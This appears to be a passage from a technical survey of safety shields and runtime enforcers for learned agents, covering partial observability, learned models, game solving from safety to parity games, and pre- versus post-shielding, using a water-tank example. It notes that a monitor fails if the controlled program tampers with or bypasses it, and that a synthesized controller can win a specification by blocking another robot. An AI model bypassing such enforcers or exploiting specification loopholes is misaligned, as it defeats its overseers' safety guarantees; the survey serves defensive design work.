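With a version that passed the check, the collision rules reduced the collision rates of four trained agents from 1–4% to zero. A fifth agent, which had no access to the lidar data, collided in 78% of runs without a shield and in none with the collision rules. Its success rate rose from 22% to 40%, and to 69% when the shield also prevented repetition and chose a safe action close to the agent's own.

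The method assumes that the robot's current position and action determine its next position, so the guarantee does not cover a robot whose wheels slip. The check also includes situations that a shielded robot can never reach, so it may reject a shield that would have worked.

### When the state is only partly visible

A shield also needs enough information to identify the environment's current state. Suppose the valve is closed and the tank's gauge gives the same reading for levels 1 and 2. The controller has to open the valve at level 1 and leave it closed at level 2, so no action is safe for both. Remembering earlier readings does not help. Opening is safe only at level 1, and the water has to pass through level 2 to get there. Because the gauge does not show when the water falls from level 2 to level 1, the specification is unrealizable with this gauge.

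The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent receives an observation instead of the state. The agent can know at most how probable each state is, given everything it has observed and done. There are infinitely many such probability distributions, and computing the best policy is undecidable in general, even with a complete model.

Carr and colleagues use the fact that safety is easier, because whether a safe policy exists depends only on which states are possible, not on how probable they are. Their shield therefore tracks the set of possible states. After each action, it works out every state that could follow and removes those that do not fit the new observation. It allows an action only if the agent can stay safe from every set that could result. The problem is now decidable but EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow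 exponentially with the number of states, partly because n states form 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets.

In six grid-world tasks with up to a few thousand states, each shield was computed within minutes. Agents trained without a shield broke the rules in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, while shielded agents never did. In a task with hidden traps, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield and reached the goal after about 47 steps with it.

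The shield was less useful in a task where the agent has to escape from a faster robot that it can see only at close range. The shield has to block any move that would cause a collision from even one of the robot's possible positions, and most of the blocked moves were very unlikely to cause one. The shield therefore barely improved the agent's reward, and Carr and colleagues note that such blocking could even reduce it. If the agent scans the whole grid instead of moving, it can rule out some of the robot's possible positions, and the shield can then allow more moves.

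When several agents cannot communicate, each must also allow for whatever the others might do. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, first compute a shield for the whole group and then derive one for each agent. The group's shield converts the safe joint actions into a separate list for each agent, chosen so that any combination of actions from the lists is safe. Each agent's own shield tracks the situations consistent with that agent's observations and allows only actions that are on the agent's list in all of them.

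The experiments used agents that chose at random among the allowed actions on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles. The cautious shield requires only that the next state be safe, while the permissive shield's requirement depends on what the agents observe.

| Agents | Range of sight | Shield | Collision | Shield found no safe action | All reached their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | none | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
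| 2 | 2 cells | cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 2 cells | permissive | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 1 cell | permissive | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | 0 cells | permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | – | none | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| 3 | 2 cells | permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 1 cell | permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |

The cautious shield often made the agents stay where they were, so they rarely collided with anything but also made little progress. The permissive shield worked well until the agents saw too little, and then it often had no safe action left. The table lists these cases separately from collisions, but a real robot would still have to do something. The check by Kim and colleagues is meant to rule out this kind of failure in advance.

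A shield can sometimes use memory to make up for what an agent cannot observe. In one example, two blind agents have to pass each other on a small grid. Yang and Yoshida specified a sequence of three safe joint states, which each agent's shield follows by counting steps. A rule based only on the agents' current observations could not help, because these never change.

### Models learned from data

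When nobody knows the environment well enough to write a model, an algorithm can estimate one from observations, but observations cannot prove that something never happens. Suppose the tank's level rises by 2 on average once in every 1,000 steps with the valve open. A record of 100 such steps has about a 90% chance of containing no rise of 2, and a model that includes only what the record contains would then have the flaw described above.

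Hamel-De le Court and colleagues obtain their sets of possible probabilities by estimating a range for each transition. After 100 steps without a rise of 2, the standard 95% range for its probability runs from 0 to 3.6%. After 10,000 such steps, the upper end falls to about 0.04%, but it never reaches zero. To exclude a transition altogether, they need someone who knows the environment to supply an assumption, either that the possible transitions are known or that every real transition has at least a certain minimum probability.

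All the ranges must also be correct at once. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, a model with 1,000 transitions almost certainly contains errors. To give 95% confidence in the whole model, the method makes each range wide enough that its chance of being wrong is at most 0.005%.

With 95% confidence, the model contains the true probabilities, and if it does, the chance of a violation stays below a limit the designer has chosen. Otherwise, the proof guarantees nothing, and the designer cannot tell this from the shield itself.

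In tests on media streaming, a grid world and versions of Pac-Man, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. Their shields met the safety limit in every test. Shields built from single best estimates often missed it when samples were few, although the agents using them often earned high rewards. With few samples, agents using the cautious shields earned less, and in one version of Pac-Man the probability ranges were at first too wide for any shield to meet the limit. With more samples, the rewards came close to those of a shield built from the true probabilities. The samples came from a simulator, so the guarantee carries over to a real system only as far as the simulator matches it.

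Tappler et al. (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, learn the structure of the model from data as well as its probabilities.

### The perception gap

All these guarantees apply to the labels assigned to states. A shield can keep the system out of every state labelled "collision", but as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out, it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. Alshiekh and colleagues define the label as a function of the true state, but in a real car it is computed from camera images, often by a neural network. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, the shield lets the car drive on, even though the proof is still valid.

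When Kim and colleagues added the rule against repetition, the agent without lidar data collided in about 1% of runs, even though the shield had the lidar readings and satisfied every rule. The lidar measures only in certain directions, and some obstacles lay between the beams. Kim and colleagues suggest adding more sensors.

An engineer can include perception errors in the model by treating the network's output as an observation that may be wrong. The shield then tracks the set of possible states, as in the method of Carr and colleagues. The errors need a limit, for example that the network never misjudges a distance by more than a metre, because observations carry no information if any output can occur in any state. Such a limit is hard to prove for a neural network. An error rate measured on test images is easier to obtain, but it supports only a probabilistic guarantee, and only while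 the images the network receives in use resemble the test images.

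## Solving the game and extracting a controller

Once the rules and the model are fixed, an algorithm has to find the winning region, the set of states from which the controller can avoid every violation whatever the environment does. For safety properties this is easy. The algorithm starts from the failed states and works backwards:

1. Mark every failed state as losing.
2. Go through the other states. If every action available in a state has at least one possible outcome that is already marked, mark that state too.
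3. Repeat step 2 until a round marks nothing new.

The unmarked states form the controller's winning region. The marked set is called the environment's attractor because the environment can force a failure from any state in it.

A program can avoid rechecking every state in each round by keeping a count, for each state, of the actions that are still safe. When it marks a state, it looks up the actions that can lead there, crosses them out and lowers the counts. When a state's count reaches zero, the program marks that state too. It handles each possible outcome only once, so the running time is linear in the size of the game, meaning the total number of states, actions and outcomes. The main difficulty is that this size usually grows exponentially with the number of variables.

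### The solved tank

In the small tank, the valve is locked if it has just switched and free otherwise. The five safe levels, two valve positions and two lock conditions give 20 states that have not failed. These states have 30 actions in total, two in each free state and one in each locked state, and the actions have 75 possible outcomes.

The first round marks three states as losing. If the valve is locked open at level 4 or 5, a rise of 2 overflows the tank. If it is locked closed at level 1, a fall of 1 empties it. The second round marks nothing new, so 17 states are winning. The table shows which actions are safe in each.

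| Valve | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed, free | open | stay closed | stay closed | stay closed | stay closed |
| closed, locked | lost | stay closed | stay closed | stay closed | stay closed |
| open, free | stay open | stay open | either | close | close |
| open, locked | stay open | stay open | stay open | lost | lost |

Opening the closed valve at level 2 is unsafe because it may lead to a marked state, level 4 with the valve locked open. A program that checked only whether the next level is safe would allow it. Closing the valve at level 2 is also unsafe, because the level may fall to 1 and then to 0.

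The controller has a choice in only one state, level 3 with the valve open and free. A learned agent could decide there whether to close the valve or wait. There is so little choice because the tank is small. With 100 safe levels and the same rules, the controller has a choice in 191 of the 200 free states.

If the safe levels are only 1 to 4, the algorithm needs more rounds, and it marks all 16 states:

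| Round | States marked |
|---|---|
| 1 | locked open at levels 3 and 4; locked closed at level 1 |
| 2 | closed and free at level 1 |
| 3 | closed at level 2, free or locked |
| 4 | closed at level 3, free or locked; open and free at level 3 |
| 5 | the remaining seven |

No controller exists for this tank. The rounds also provide the environment's counterstrategy, which is to always choose an outcome marked in an earlier round. From level 4 with the valve closed and free, the environment lets the level fall to 3, 2 and 1. The controller then has to open the valve, and the level rises by 2 twice, reaching 5. This takes five steps, which matches the algorithm marking the starting state in round five.

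### Reading off the controller

In a safety game, the controller follows almost directly from the winning region. In each winning state, the program keeps the actions whose outcomes all lie in the winning region. At least one such action exists, since the algorithm would otherwise have marked the state as losing. A controller that always picks one of these actions, by any method, never leaves the winning region and so never fails.

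Any action that the program discarded has some outcome in the marked set, from which the environment can force a failure, so no winning strategy can use it. The kept actions form the most permissive strategy, which allows everything that any winning strategy could do. Every safety game has exactly one such strategy. This makes safety games well suited to learned agents, because the engineer does not have to guess which of many safe controllers will allow the best behaviour.

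The algorithm shows that the game is determined, which means that in every state one of the two players has a winning strategy, the controller in the unmarked states and the environment in the marked ones. It also shows that both strategies are memoryless, because the right action depends only on the current state, so a lookup table with one row per state is enough to run the controller.

### Goals that must recur

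Liveness properties need more than one attractor. The simplest case is a Büchi game, in which the controller has to visit some target state infinitely often. Suppose the valve must close again and again because someone can clean a filter in the tank's inflow pipe only while it is closed. The target states are then those with the valve closed.

The algorithm first computes the states from which the controller can force a visit to a target, using the same attractor computation with the players' roles exchanged. It then discards every target from which the controller cannot guarantee staying among those states, because the play might never reach a target again after visiting it. It repeats both steps with the remaining targets until it discards none.

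In the tank's winning region, the valve is closed in nine states. From four others, the controller can force it to close. In the remaining four, the valve is open at level 1 or 2, where closing is unsafe, and the environment can keep it open forever by adding no water. The controller may end up in one of these four states after it opens the valve at level 1, so the algorithm discards the target "level 1, closed and free". In the next round it discards the closed states at level 2, because the level may fall to 1. It continues upwards, and after five rounds no target is left, so no controller can guarantee that the valve keeps closing.

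Such computations have a compact notation. Let C(S) be the set of states in which the controller has an action whose outcomes all lie in S. The winning region of a safety game is the largest set W that satisfies

W = Safe ∩ C(W)

Logicians call this a greatest fixpoint and write it νW. An algorithm can compute it by starting with all states and removing those that break the equation. A least fixpoint, written μ, starts with no states and adds more. For a Büchi game with target set T, the winning region is

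νZ. μY. (T ∩ C(Z)) ∪ C(Y)

The inner fixpoint collects the states from which the controller can force a visit to a target, and the outer fixpoint discards unsuitable targets. Each outer round takes linear time and discards at least one target, so the total time is at most quadratic.

A GR(1) game adds a third level, because the controller also wins if the environment breaks one of its recurring assumptions. With assumptions J₁ to Jₘ and guarantees K₁ to Kₙ, the winning region is

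νZ. ⋂ⱼ μY. ⋃ᵢ νX. (Kⱼ ∩ C(Z)) ∪ C(Y) ∪ (¬Jᵢ ∩ C(X))

For each guarantee Kⱼ, a state is good for the controller if the controller has reached Kⱼ and can continue, can move closer to Kⱼ, or can stay among states where some assumption Jᵢ is false until the environment lets it move closer. If the environment never lets it move closer, Jᵢ stays false forever and the specification is satisfied. This is harmless when the environment causes the violation, but the controller can also cause it. For example, if the specification assumes that another robot will visit a corner, a synthesized robot can win by parking there and blocking it.

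For the tank, a suitable assumption is that, infinitely often, the valve is closed or the level has just risen. This makes the specification realizable because the environment can no longer keep the valve open by adding nothing, so the level eventually reaches 3 or more and the controller can close the valve.

Solving a GR(1) game takes time proportional to the number of assumptions times the number of guarantees times the square of the number of states. The resulting controller needs a little memory to track which guarantee it is pursuing. For example, a robot that must keep visiting two offices needs a record of which one it visited last to select the correct turn at a junction between them.

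### From full LTL to parity games

Specifications in full LTL can mix safety and liveness in ways that fit none of these forms. The standard method translates the formula into a deterministic automaton, which reads the run step by step and is always in exactly one state. The automaton must be deterministic because the controller has to act on what has happened so far. A nondeterministic automaton can check "eventually always p" by guessing the moment from which p holds forever, but a controller cannot rely on that guess because the environment can still make it wrong.

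The automaton attaches a number, also called a priority, to each step. The run satisfies the formula if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even. Here are three examples:

- "Always eventually p" gives 2 to the steps where p holds and 1 to the others.
- "Eventually always p" gives 0 to the steps where p holds and 1 to the others.
- "Every request eventually gets a grant" gives 1 to the steps where a request is waiting and 2 to the others.

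In the second example, if p fails only finitely often, the number 1 eventually stops appearing and 0 is the highest number left. If p fails infinitely often, 1 keeps appearing and the controller loses.

The algorithm then runs the automaton alongside the model of the environment, which produces a parity game. Each state of the game pairs a state of the model with a state of the automaton and takes its number from the automaton state.

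Parity games are determined, and both players have memoryless winning strategies. The controller is again a lookup table, but its rows are the states of the combined game, so it has to keep running the automaton as memory. Other ways of writing the winning condition do not guarantee memoryless strategies for both players. In *Solving Streett and Emerson-Lei Games with Universal Trees*, Hausmann, Jurdzinski and Piterman (2026) give a small game in which the controller has to make several events recur and can win only by alternating between two moves in the same state.

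Zielonka's recursive algorithm is perhaps the simplest way to solve a parity game. Suppose the highest number in the game is even, so the controller wins any play that visits it infinitely often.

1. Compute the set A of states from which the controller can force a visit to the highest number.
2. Take A away and solve the smaller game that is left.
3. If the environment wins nowhere in the smaller game, the controller wins everywhere. Either the play visits A infinitely often, so the highest number recurs, or it stays in the smaller game from some point on, where the controller wins anyway.
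4. If the environment wins in some region of the smaller game, it wins there in the whole game too. The controller cannot escape into A, because any state with a way for the controller to force entry to A already belongs to A.
5. Add all the states from which the environment can force entry to that region, take them away as well, and solve what is left. The environment wins the removed states, and the solution of the remaining game decides the others.

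If the highest number is odd, the two players swap roles. Each call can make two further calls on games only slightly smaller, so the worst-case time is exponential. Such cases are rare in practice, and the algorithm is still among the fastest.

### Why liveness has no most permissive strategy

There is no longer a most permissive strategy once the controller has to make something happen. Suppose the tank is at level 3, the valve is open and free, and the valve must eventually close. The controller may close it at once, after one step, or after a thousand steps. Each of these strategies wins, because if the level rises in the meantime, the controller has to close the valve anyway. A strategy that allowed everything they allow would have to permit waiting for any number of steps, and so would also permit waiting for ever. If the controller does wait for ever and the environment adds no water,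 the valve never closes.

A shield for this requirement therefore has to forbid some correct behavior. One solution is to set a deadline, which turns the requirement into a safety property. But no deadline is best, because a longer one always allows more behavior.

Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002) proved in *Permissive Strategies* that every parity game has a useful substitute, a winning strategy that allows all the behaviour of all *memoryless* winning strategies. In the tank, a memoryless strategy either always closes the valve at level 3 or always waits there, and only the one that closes it wins. The substitute must therefore allow the valve to close at once, but it need not allow any waiting.

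The construction turns the parity game into a safety game by adding counters. For each odd number, a counter records how many times the play has visited a state with that number since the last visit to a state with a higher number. The controller loses if the count exceeds the total number of states with that odd number.

Every memoryless winning strategy obeys this rule. If the counter for an odd number exceeded its limit, the play would have visited the same state twice without seeing a higher number in between. The environment could then repeat that loop for ever, because a memoryless strategy responds the same way each time, and the highest recurring number would be odd, which violates the parity condition. Conversely, any play that obeys the rule satisfies the parity condition, because if the highest recurring number were odd, its counter would eventually exceed the limit.

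The most permissive strategy of the new safety game is the one Bernet and colleagues wanted. It gives the agent some freedom even when the specification includes liveness properties, but the counters enlarge the game. If there are a thousand states for each of five odd numbers, the counters have about 10¹⁵ possible combinations.

### How fast parity games can be solved

For decades nobody knew whether a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games existed. There was reason to hope for one, because winning strategies are memoryless, so anyone can quickly check a proposed strategy for either player. Few natural problems with this property have turned out to be hard. But the best deterministic algorithms took about n^√n steps for n states, or a number of steps whose exponent grew in proportion to the number of priorities.

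In 2017 Cristian Calude, Sanjay Jain, Bakhadyr Khoussainov, Wei Li and Frank Stephan found a quasipolynomial algorithm for solving parity games, a result that *Favorite Theorems* (2024) describes as surprising. Quasipolynomial functions such as n^(log n) grow faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. For n = 1,000, n^(log n) is about 10³⁰, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹. With n states and c priorities, their algorithm takes on the order of n^(log c + 6) steps, so doubling the number of priorities raises the exponent by 1.

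The algorithm again follows the play with a memory that detects loops, but this memory is much smaller than a set of counters. It has about log n entries, one for each power of two up to the number of states. An entry for 2ⁱ is evidence that the play contains 2ⁱ moments where the highest number between each moment and the next favoured the same player. Once there are more such moments than states, some state must have occurred at two of them, so the play contains a loop that favours that player. Since each entry has about c possible values, the memory has about c^(log n) states, which equals n^(log c).

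Researchers have since found several other quasipolynomial algorithms. Hausmann and colleagues explain that all of them rely on universal trees. A universal tree is large enough to fit every tree with a given depth and number of leaves, and its size determines the running time. Versions of Zielonka's algorithm can also use universal trees to limit the number of recursive calls. But even the smallest universal trees have quasipolynomial size, so a polynomial algorithm needed a different idea.

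In *Attractors Is All You Need* (November 2025), van der Heijden announced a polynomial-time algorithm with a running time of order n²(n + m) for n states and m moves. It uses a new type of attractor to look for the smallest dominion, a region in which one player can win without ever leaving. It then removes that region and repeats until the game is empty. Specialists did not adopt the result. Nine months later, Hausmann and colleagues still gave the quasipolynomial bounds as the state of the art and set out to extend them to other games.

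### Games with chance and costs

Progress then came from more general games. In a simple stochastic game, the moves from some states are random, and the controller tries to maximize its probability of reaching a goal while an opponent tries to minimize it. Such a game could model a drone that faces both random wind and other aircraft. A mean-payoff game has no random moves, but every move has a reward, and the controller tries to maximize the long-run average. An engineer could use one to find a tank controller that guarantees the lowest possible average energy use.

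*The Number of Tropical Order Types and Coherent Matching Fields* (2026) points out that parity games are a special case of mean-payoff games. In a game with n states, the usual translation gives a state numbered p the reward (−n)ᵖ. With ten states, a state numbered 3 has a reward of −1,000 and a state numbered 2 has a reward of 100. Even if the other nine states in a loop were all numbered 2, their rewards would total only 900, so the loop's average would be negative. In general, a loop has a positive average reward exactly when its highest number is even. Nobody knows a polynomial-time translation in the other direction.

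*A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, October 2026) gives a quasipolynomial algorithm for simple stochastic games. Each state has a value, the controller's probability of winning if both sides play optimally. One can approximate these values by starting with a guess and repeatedly recomputing each state's value from those of the states that follow, taking the largest where the controller moves, the smallest where the opponent moves, and the average where chance decides. With a slight discount on later steps, the guesses always converge to a single solution, but they may need exponentially many rounds.

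Soleymani and Farina instead enclose the solution in a cube with one dimension for each value. In every round, they move one face in each dimension inwards by an eighth of the cube's side. After 104 rounds, the side has shrunk from 1 to less than a millionth. The hard part is knowing which of two opposite faces can move without cutting off the solution. To find out, the algorithm solves problems with at most half as many dimensions, but their answers are reliable only when the solution is extremely close to a face. It then combines many of these answers by majority vote, a technique borrowed from machine learning, to make them reliable at the required distance.

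The method also covers mean-payoff games and parity games that include chance, because known translations connect these games. An unreleased OpenAI model produced similar results at the same time. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of that model's results, lists quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. According to Soleymani and Farina, those algorithms rely on the fact that raising the value of one state never lowers the recomputed value of another. Their own algorithm does not, so the two lines of work support each other.

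A polynomial-time algorithm followed within weeks. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports that it finds optimal strategies in stochastic zero-sum games with perfect information, a class that includes simple stochastic games. Soleymani and Farina had noted in October that a polynomial-time algorithm for simple stochastic games would also yield one for stochastic parity games and mean-payoff games. Ordinary parity games are a special case of both, so they can now be solved in polynomial time too.

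Kalai also reports a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations does not depend on the size of the numbers in the problem. This may offer a second route, since *The Number of Tropical Order Types and Coherent Matching Fields* recalls a theorem that such an algorithm would solve mean-payoff games in polynomial time if it is combinatorial, as many classical pivoting methods are.

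### What the new algorithms change for synthesis

These results matter for full LTL. They don't help with GR(1) specifications or with shields for safety rules, where the attractor computation was already linear. Even for full LTL, the parity game is often not the bottleneck. Hausmann and colleagues note that the most efficient translations from LTL first produce an Emerson-Lei game, whose winning condition can be any combination of statements that some event recurs, built with "and", "or" and "not". Converting this to a parity game can multiply the number of states by c!, where c is the number of different events, which is a factor of 3,628,800 for ten events.

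| Game | The controller wins if | Cost of solving |
|---|---|---|
| safety | no failed state ever occurs | linear |
| Büchi | target states recur | at most quadratic |
| GR(1) | all guarantees recur, or some assumption does not | quadratic in the number of states |
| parity | the highest recurring number is even | quasipolynomial since 2017, polynomial since 2026 |
| Streett | for each listed pair of events, the second recurs if the first does | co-NP-complete |
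| Emerson-Lei | a given combination of recurring events occurs | PSPACE-complete |

The last two entries mean that a polynomial algorithm for those games is very unlikely. Hausmann and colleagues solve the games directly, without building a parity game. The earlier worst-case bounds contained a factor of (c!)², and theirs contain only c!, which for ten events is an improvement by a factor of several million. Their controllers also use as little memory as possible, whereas a controller extracted from the parity game may use much more than it needs.

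Worst-case bounds are also a poor guide to typical games. Strategy iteration starts with any strategy for the controller, works out the opponent's best reply, switches to better actions where they exist, and repeats. It can take exponential time but is usually fast. Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026), in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, offer an explanation for games without chance. They take a worst-case game and add a little random noise to its rewards. A variant of strategy iteration then solves the game in polynomial time on average, so the slow cases depend on exact reward values. The explanation does not extend to games with chance because, as they note, strategy iteration can take more than polynomial time on Markov decision processes even with such noise.

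Some algorithms compute only the value of each state or the identity of the winner, so extracting a controller is a separate problem. In a safety game, this takes one pass over the actions. In a mean-payoff game, keeping every action that preserves the value does not work, because the controller might postpone the profitable move forever. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (2026) reports that finding a controller is as hard as solving the game, even when the values are known. A fast algorithm for the values can still be used to find a controller by deleting one action at a time and solving the game again. If the values change, the action is restored; otherwise it stays deleted. When each state has a single action left, those actions form the controller. This method requires solving the game about once per action.

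## Turning the solution into a runtime enforcer

The lookup table from a solved game can run the tank on its own, but it doesn't account for saving energy. A runtime enforcer leaves the decisions to another program, such as a learned agent, and uses the table only to check and correct them. Long before anyone used such enforcers with neural networks, security researchers studied which rules an enforcer can guarantee if it sees only what the program has done so far.

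### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analyses monitors that watch a program as it runs and halt it when it is about to break a rule. It models them as security automata, which read each step before the program carries it out. If the automaton has a transition for the step, the program continues, and otherwise it is halted. For example, two states are enough to enforce the rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file. The states are "no file read yet" and "file read", and the second has no transition for sending.

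A monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that a run cannot satisfy again once it has broken them. The monitor cannot predict how a run will continue, and the program might stop at any point, so the monitor must halt the program as soon as the run breaks the rule, even if some continuation would have satisfied it. The monitor also cannot enforce rules that compare several runs. For example, whether a program leaks a secret depends on what it would have printed if the secret had been different, and a single run does not show that.

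Halting does not work for every safety property either. Schneider's example is the rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds. A monitor can stop the program, but time keeps passing, so the limit can still be exceeded. The tank has the same problem, because water keeps flowing if the agent is halted while the valve is open.

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) extended the monitor to an edit automaton, which can drop or insert actions as well as halt the program. They required an enforcer to always produce output that obeys the rule (soundness) and to preserve the meaning of any run that already obeys it (transparency).

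The extra powers add nothing if the program can produce any sequence of actions and the monitor must pass on each acceptable action before it sees the next. If a rule is not a safety property, some sequence breaks it but has a continuation that obeys it. To be sound, the monitor must change that sequence in case the program stops there. If the program then produces the continuation, the monitor has altered a legal run.

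*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) shows that a monitor that can delay actions can enforce some non-safety policies. For example, a policy might require any program that acts to eventually write an entry in an audit log. An edit automaton can enforce this by holding back every action until the program writes the entry, then releasing them all. If the program never writes the entry, the automaton releases nothing, and the resulting empty run satisfies the policy.

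This works for infinite renewal properties, where an infinite run obeys the rule exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. The class includes all safety properties and some liveness properties. The rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens falls outside the class. A program can open a second file before closing the first, a third before closing the second, and so on. It closes every file, but some file is always open, so the monitor can never release the actions it is holding.

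Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, in *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (2012), use the Safety-Progress classification to describe what monitors can check and enforce. It sorts properties by how many of a run's finite beginnings have to be good. Its four basic classes are:

| Class | Beginnings that must be good | Example |
|---|---|---|
| safety | all | The level never exceeds 5. |
| guarantee | at least one | The level reaches 5 at some time. |
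| response | infinitely many | The valve is closed again and again. |
| persistence | all but finitely many | The valve stays closed from some point on. |

Infinite renewal properties correspond to the response class, which includes all safety and guarantee properties. Delay does not help with the persistence example, because no finite observation can show that the valve has opened for the last time.

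A monitor can delay an action only while nothing depends on the action's effects. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and acts on the reply, which cannot arrive until the monitor releases the email. A robot has the same problem at every step, because what it observes next depends on what it has just done. At level 1, the tank can run dry while a monitor holds back the command to open the valve.

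An enforcer for a robot therefore has to output some action at every step, which makes enforcers harder to combine. Schneider's monitors can run side by side and together enforce all their rules, because halting a program earlier never breaks a safety property. The tank's shield has to come from a single game that includes both the level rule and the valve-switching rule, because separate shields for the two rules could conflict. The level shield would allow opening the valve at level 2, since under the level rule alone the valve could close again at once. If the level then rose to 4, the level shield would require the valve to close and the switching shield would require it to stay open.

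### Correcting a circuit without delay

The shields that Bloem and colleagues proposed for hardware in 2015 act within the same step. They must ensure correctness, meaning that the output always obeys the rules. They must also ensure minimum interference, meaning that a shield may change the circuit's output only when a violation has become unavoidable in the worst case. Without this second condition, a shield could keep every traffic light red forever.

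Bloem and colleagues call a shield k-stabilizing if, after an error, it may deviate from the circuit's output for at most k consecutive steps, including the step of the error. If the circuit makes another error before this recovery period ends, the shield switches permanently to a fail-safe mode, where it still enforces the rules but no longer limits its deviations.

For example, suppose the farm road has a green light and the circuit switches the highway straight to green, without the required moment of red for both. The shield could leave the farm road on green, but it would then have to correct the circuit again at the next step. A 1-stabilizing shield instead shows red to both roads, because that needs only one correction.

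After a correction, the shield needs a state from which to check the circuit's next output. It cannot determine which legal output the circuit should have given, so it tracks all the possibilities in parallel. It counts a new error only if the next output fits none of them, a principle that Bloem and colleagues describe as "innocent until proved guilty". This tracking makes the worst-case time exponential in the number of states needed to express the rules.

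The shield is a winning strategy in a safety game. A strategy loses if its corrected output breaks a rule, or if it changes the circuit's output outside a recovery period. The algorithm starts with k = 1 and raises k until it finds a winning strategy. For some rules, no k is large enough. Suppose a circuit must choose one of two behaviours at the start and keep to it for ever, but its first output fits neither. The shield has to pick one, and if the circuit follows the other, the shield must correct it at every step from then on. A variant of the algorithm that uses a Büchi game can determine whether some finite k is large enough.

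For the traffic light, the tool computed a 1-stabilizing shield in a fraction of a second. It needed 5 bits of memory and 41 logic gates. Bloem and colleagues planted two rare bugs in a traffic-light controller, and the shield corrected each one in the step where it appeared. They also shielded an arbiter that decides which part of a chip may use a shared bus, with growing sets of rules:

| Rules | States | Smallest k | Time |
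|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 1, 2, 4 | 8 | 2 | 7.8 s |
| 1, 3, 4 | 15 | 2 | 65 s |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 18 | 2 | 242 s |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 12 | not found | over an hour |

The number of states does not reliably predict how long synthesis takes. Rules 1, 2 and 3 took 0.1 seconds, while another set of rules, also with 12 states, took more than an hour. The shield has to set seven signals for that set, compared with three for rules 1, 2 and 3.

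Liveness rules needed a deadline, and its effect on running time and circuit size varied just as much. For "p eventually happens" with a deadline of 256 steps, the tool took 33 seconds and produced 134 gates. For a rule that one event must come before another, extending the deadline from 12 to 16 steps raised the time from 5 to 377 seconds and the size from 2,901 to 13,140 gates.

A component that isn't informed of a correction can also continue as if its original output had taken effect. A planted bug made the arbiter try to start a second transfer before the first had ended, and the shield blocked the attempt. The arbiter's internal count continued as if the second transfer had started, so it requested nothing until that transfer would have ended.

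Unlike such a circuit, a learning agent makes mistakes all the time at first, so a shield designed for rare errors would soon end up in its fail-safe mode. The agent also observes the state again after each step, so the shield can check the agent's next action against the actual level and valve position, without tracking what the agent might have intended.

### Offering actions or replacing them

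A shield can act before or after a learned agent chooses an action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls these two designs pre-shielding and post-shielding. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the agent's choice and replaces any unsafe action with a safe one.

Alechina and Logan describe the pre-shield as a finite machine that outputs a set of actions at each step. The set contains the actions that the solved game kept for the current state. A post-shield uses the same set and a rule for choosing a replacement action. The following example applies both shields to the small tank with safe levels 1 to 5. The agent starts at level 3 with the valve open and free to switch.

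| Step | Level | Valve before | Agent prefers | Pre-shield offers | Post-shield sends | Level changes by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | open, free | open | open, closed | open | +1 |
| 2 | 4 | open, free | open | closed | closed | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | closed, locked | open | closed | closed | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | closed, free | closed | closed | closed | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | closed, free | closed | open | open | +2 |

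The post-shield overrides the agent in steps 2, 3 and 5. The valve moves the same way with the pre-shield, because when one of its two positions is unsafe, only the other is left.

The designs differ when there are more actions. Suppose the valve had ten positions and the agent preferred an unsafe one. With a pre-shield, the agent would pick its highest-rated safe position. A post-shield would have to choose for the agent, for example by taking the safe position closest to the agent's choice. If the learning algorithm ranks its actions, the post-shield can take the highest-ranked safe one, and both designs again select the same position.

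The choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield often depends on the software. Some learning algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes a pre-shield easy to add. A post-shield doesn't need this support because it only overwrites the agent's output, but doing so can interfere with learning.

The designs also differ in how much software an engineer has to trust. Schneider points out that a monitor is useless if the program can tamper with it or bypass it. With a pre-shield, the agent's software sends the final command, so a bug could make it send an action that was not on the list. A post-shield checks the command itself. An engineer can also use both.

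### How much choice is left

A permissive shield never blocks a safe action, but it may leave the agent little choice if few actions are safe. The tank with safe levels 1 to 5 offered a real choice in only 1 of its 10 free states, while one with safe levels 1 to 9 offers it in 9 of 18. In both tanks, and in any larger one, exactly nine free states have a single safe action:

- With the valve closed, it has to open at level 1 and stay closed at the top four levels.
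- With the valve open, it has to stay open at levels 1 and 2 and close at the top two levels.

A tank with N safe levels has 2N free states, so the agent has a choice in 2N − 9 of them if N is at least 5.

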